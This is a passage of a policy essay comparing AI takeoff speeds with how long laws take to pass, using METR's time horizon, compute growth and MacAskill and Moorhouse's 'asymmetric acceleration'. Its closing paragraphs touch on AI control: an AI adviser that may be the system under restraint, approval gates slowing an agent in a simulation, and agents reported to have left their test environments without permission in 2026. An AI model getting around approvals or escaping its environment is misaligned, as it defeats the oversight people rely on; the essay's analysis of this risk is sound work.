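Four of the five more recent views fall wholly or partly within Bostrom's moderate range of "months or years". This suggests that most of the current argument is within that range, although the views are not independent, since RAND drew on Davidson's work, and their start and end points differ. People who expect a takeoff of three months and people who expect one of six years regard each other as opponents, but Bostrom would call both forecasts moderate.

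Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the line between months and years, which separates these opponents much better. Bostrom's classes are still useful at the extremes. They separate the bottleneck view from the rest, and they distinguish takeoffs of minutes or hours, which none of the recent views in the table predicts.

### How far AI moves while a law is under way

Another way to judge whether a response is quick enough is to count how many times some measure of AI progress doubles while lawmakers work. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human professional. The RAND review reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that more recent data suggest the pace may be increasing.

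Other measures give different answers. According to the same review, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems the world could run at a given level of ability was growing 25-fold a year, or doubling every 2.6 months. They multiplied a 2.5-fold yearly increase in available computing power by a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency.

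| Measure and how long it took | Doublings of METR's horizon | Doublings of training compute | Doublings of the AI "population" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU's AI Omnibus, 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 3.1 |
| California's SB 53, 12 months | 1.7 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 4.6 |
| New START, 24 months | 3.4 | 4.0 to 5.2 | 9.3 |
| EU's AI Act to entry into force, 39 months | 5.6 | 6.5 to 8.4 | 15.1 |

At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have grown almost fiftyfold between the proposal of the AI Act and its entry into force. If the doubling time fell to four months, the horizon would grow more than 800-fold over a period of the same length. A bill can become outdated when a technology changes that much while the bill is under discussion. The AI Act's first draft, for example, had no rules for general-purpose models.

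But a doubling of the horizon is not a doubling of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and a system that fails half the time is not yet reliable enough to do an employee's job. Benchmarks also tend to set self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to work with other people and decide which problems deserve attention. In a METR trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved since, so the trial is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but it does show that benchmark scores, users' impressions and practical results can disagree.

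Laws also go out of date at different rates. A rule for models above a certain training cost can be outdated after two doublings, while a duty to report serious accidents may still make sense after ten. The count of doublings is therefore most useful for laws that depend on what AI can currently do.

All these figures assume a steady pace, but in Bostrom's example the pace increases. If a parliament starts work at the crossover on a law that takes eight months to pass, the system becomes about twice as capable in that time. If the parliament starts nine months later, the system becomes more than ten times as capable over the eight months it takes to pass the same law.

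### Whether institutions would speed up too

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments would not speed up enough during a takeoff to keep up with it. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, and they illustrate this by imagining the past century running ten times as fast. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

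Faster technological change causes trouble when human thought, learning and discussion do not speed up with it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration". They compare it to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology, people and institutions all became ten times as fast, nothing important would be different. If only technology sped up tenfold, the 39 months that the AI Act took to enter into force would contain more than thirty years of change at today's pace.

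Fixed schedules add to the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. American regulators met to consider it in December 2020, almost a month after the company announced its trial results, although thousands of people were dying of Covid-19 every week and officials were trying to hurry. One possible reason for the wait was a rule requiring the Food and Drug Administration to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

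The mismatch is easy to exaggerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as human research effort, comparing growth of about 2,400% a year with 4%. If we compare doubling times instead, 2.6 months against almost 18 years, the ratio is about 80. That is still far more than any parliament could match. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think growth could slow considerably, and their argument for a century of progress in a decade allows for that.

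One reply is that AI could help people govern faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They want governments to start building AI tools now for negotiation, advice and finding out what is true, and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using them. Such tools could greatly shorten some stages of a response. An AI monitor might detect a warning sign in minutes. Other tools could summarise thousands of comments on a draft law, or write technical standards like those whose lateness helped delay the AI Act's high-risk rules.

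The stages that remain human set a limit. If AI can speed up a share $s$ of a response by a factor of $k$, a response that used to take time $T$ now takes

$$T\left(1-s+\frac{s}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a law takes twelve months to pass, half of that time goes to drafting and analysis, and AI makes this half ten times as fast. The law would then take 6.6 months. Even with instant drafting and analysis it would take six, because members still have to hear from the people affected, bargain and vote. A parliament could shorten those steps too, but it would lose some of the scrutiny and consent they are meant to provide.

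Trust also limits how far a government can rely on AI advice during a takeoff, because the best adviser available may be the system it is deciding whether to restrain, or a closely related one. Officials who had used and tested weaker tools for years would be better able to judge the advice, which is a reason to introduce such tools early.

Slow institutions can also slow down an AI. Luuk added steps to his simulation that no agent could take without waiting for authorisation. With quick digital tests, this reduced the superintelligent agent's speed from 8.6 times that of the ordinary agent to 2.8 times. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on fruitless tests, so the waiting made less difference to it. A system that needed approval from a bank, a regulator or a laboratory would also have to move partly at their pace. This works only while the system cannot get around the approval,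 and the agents that left their test environments in 2026 did so without permission.
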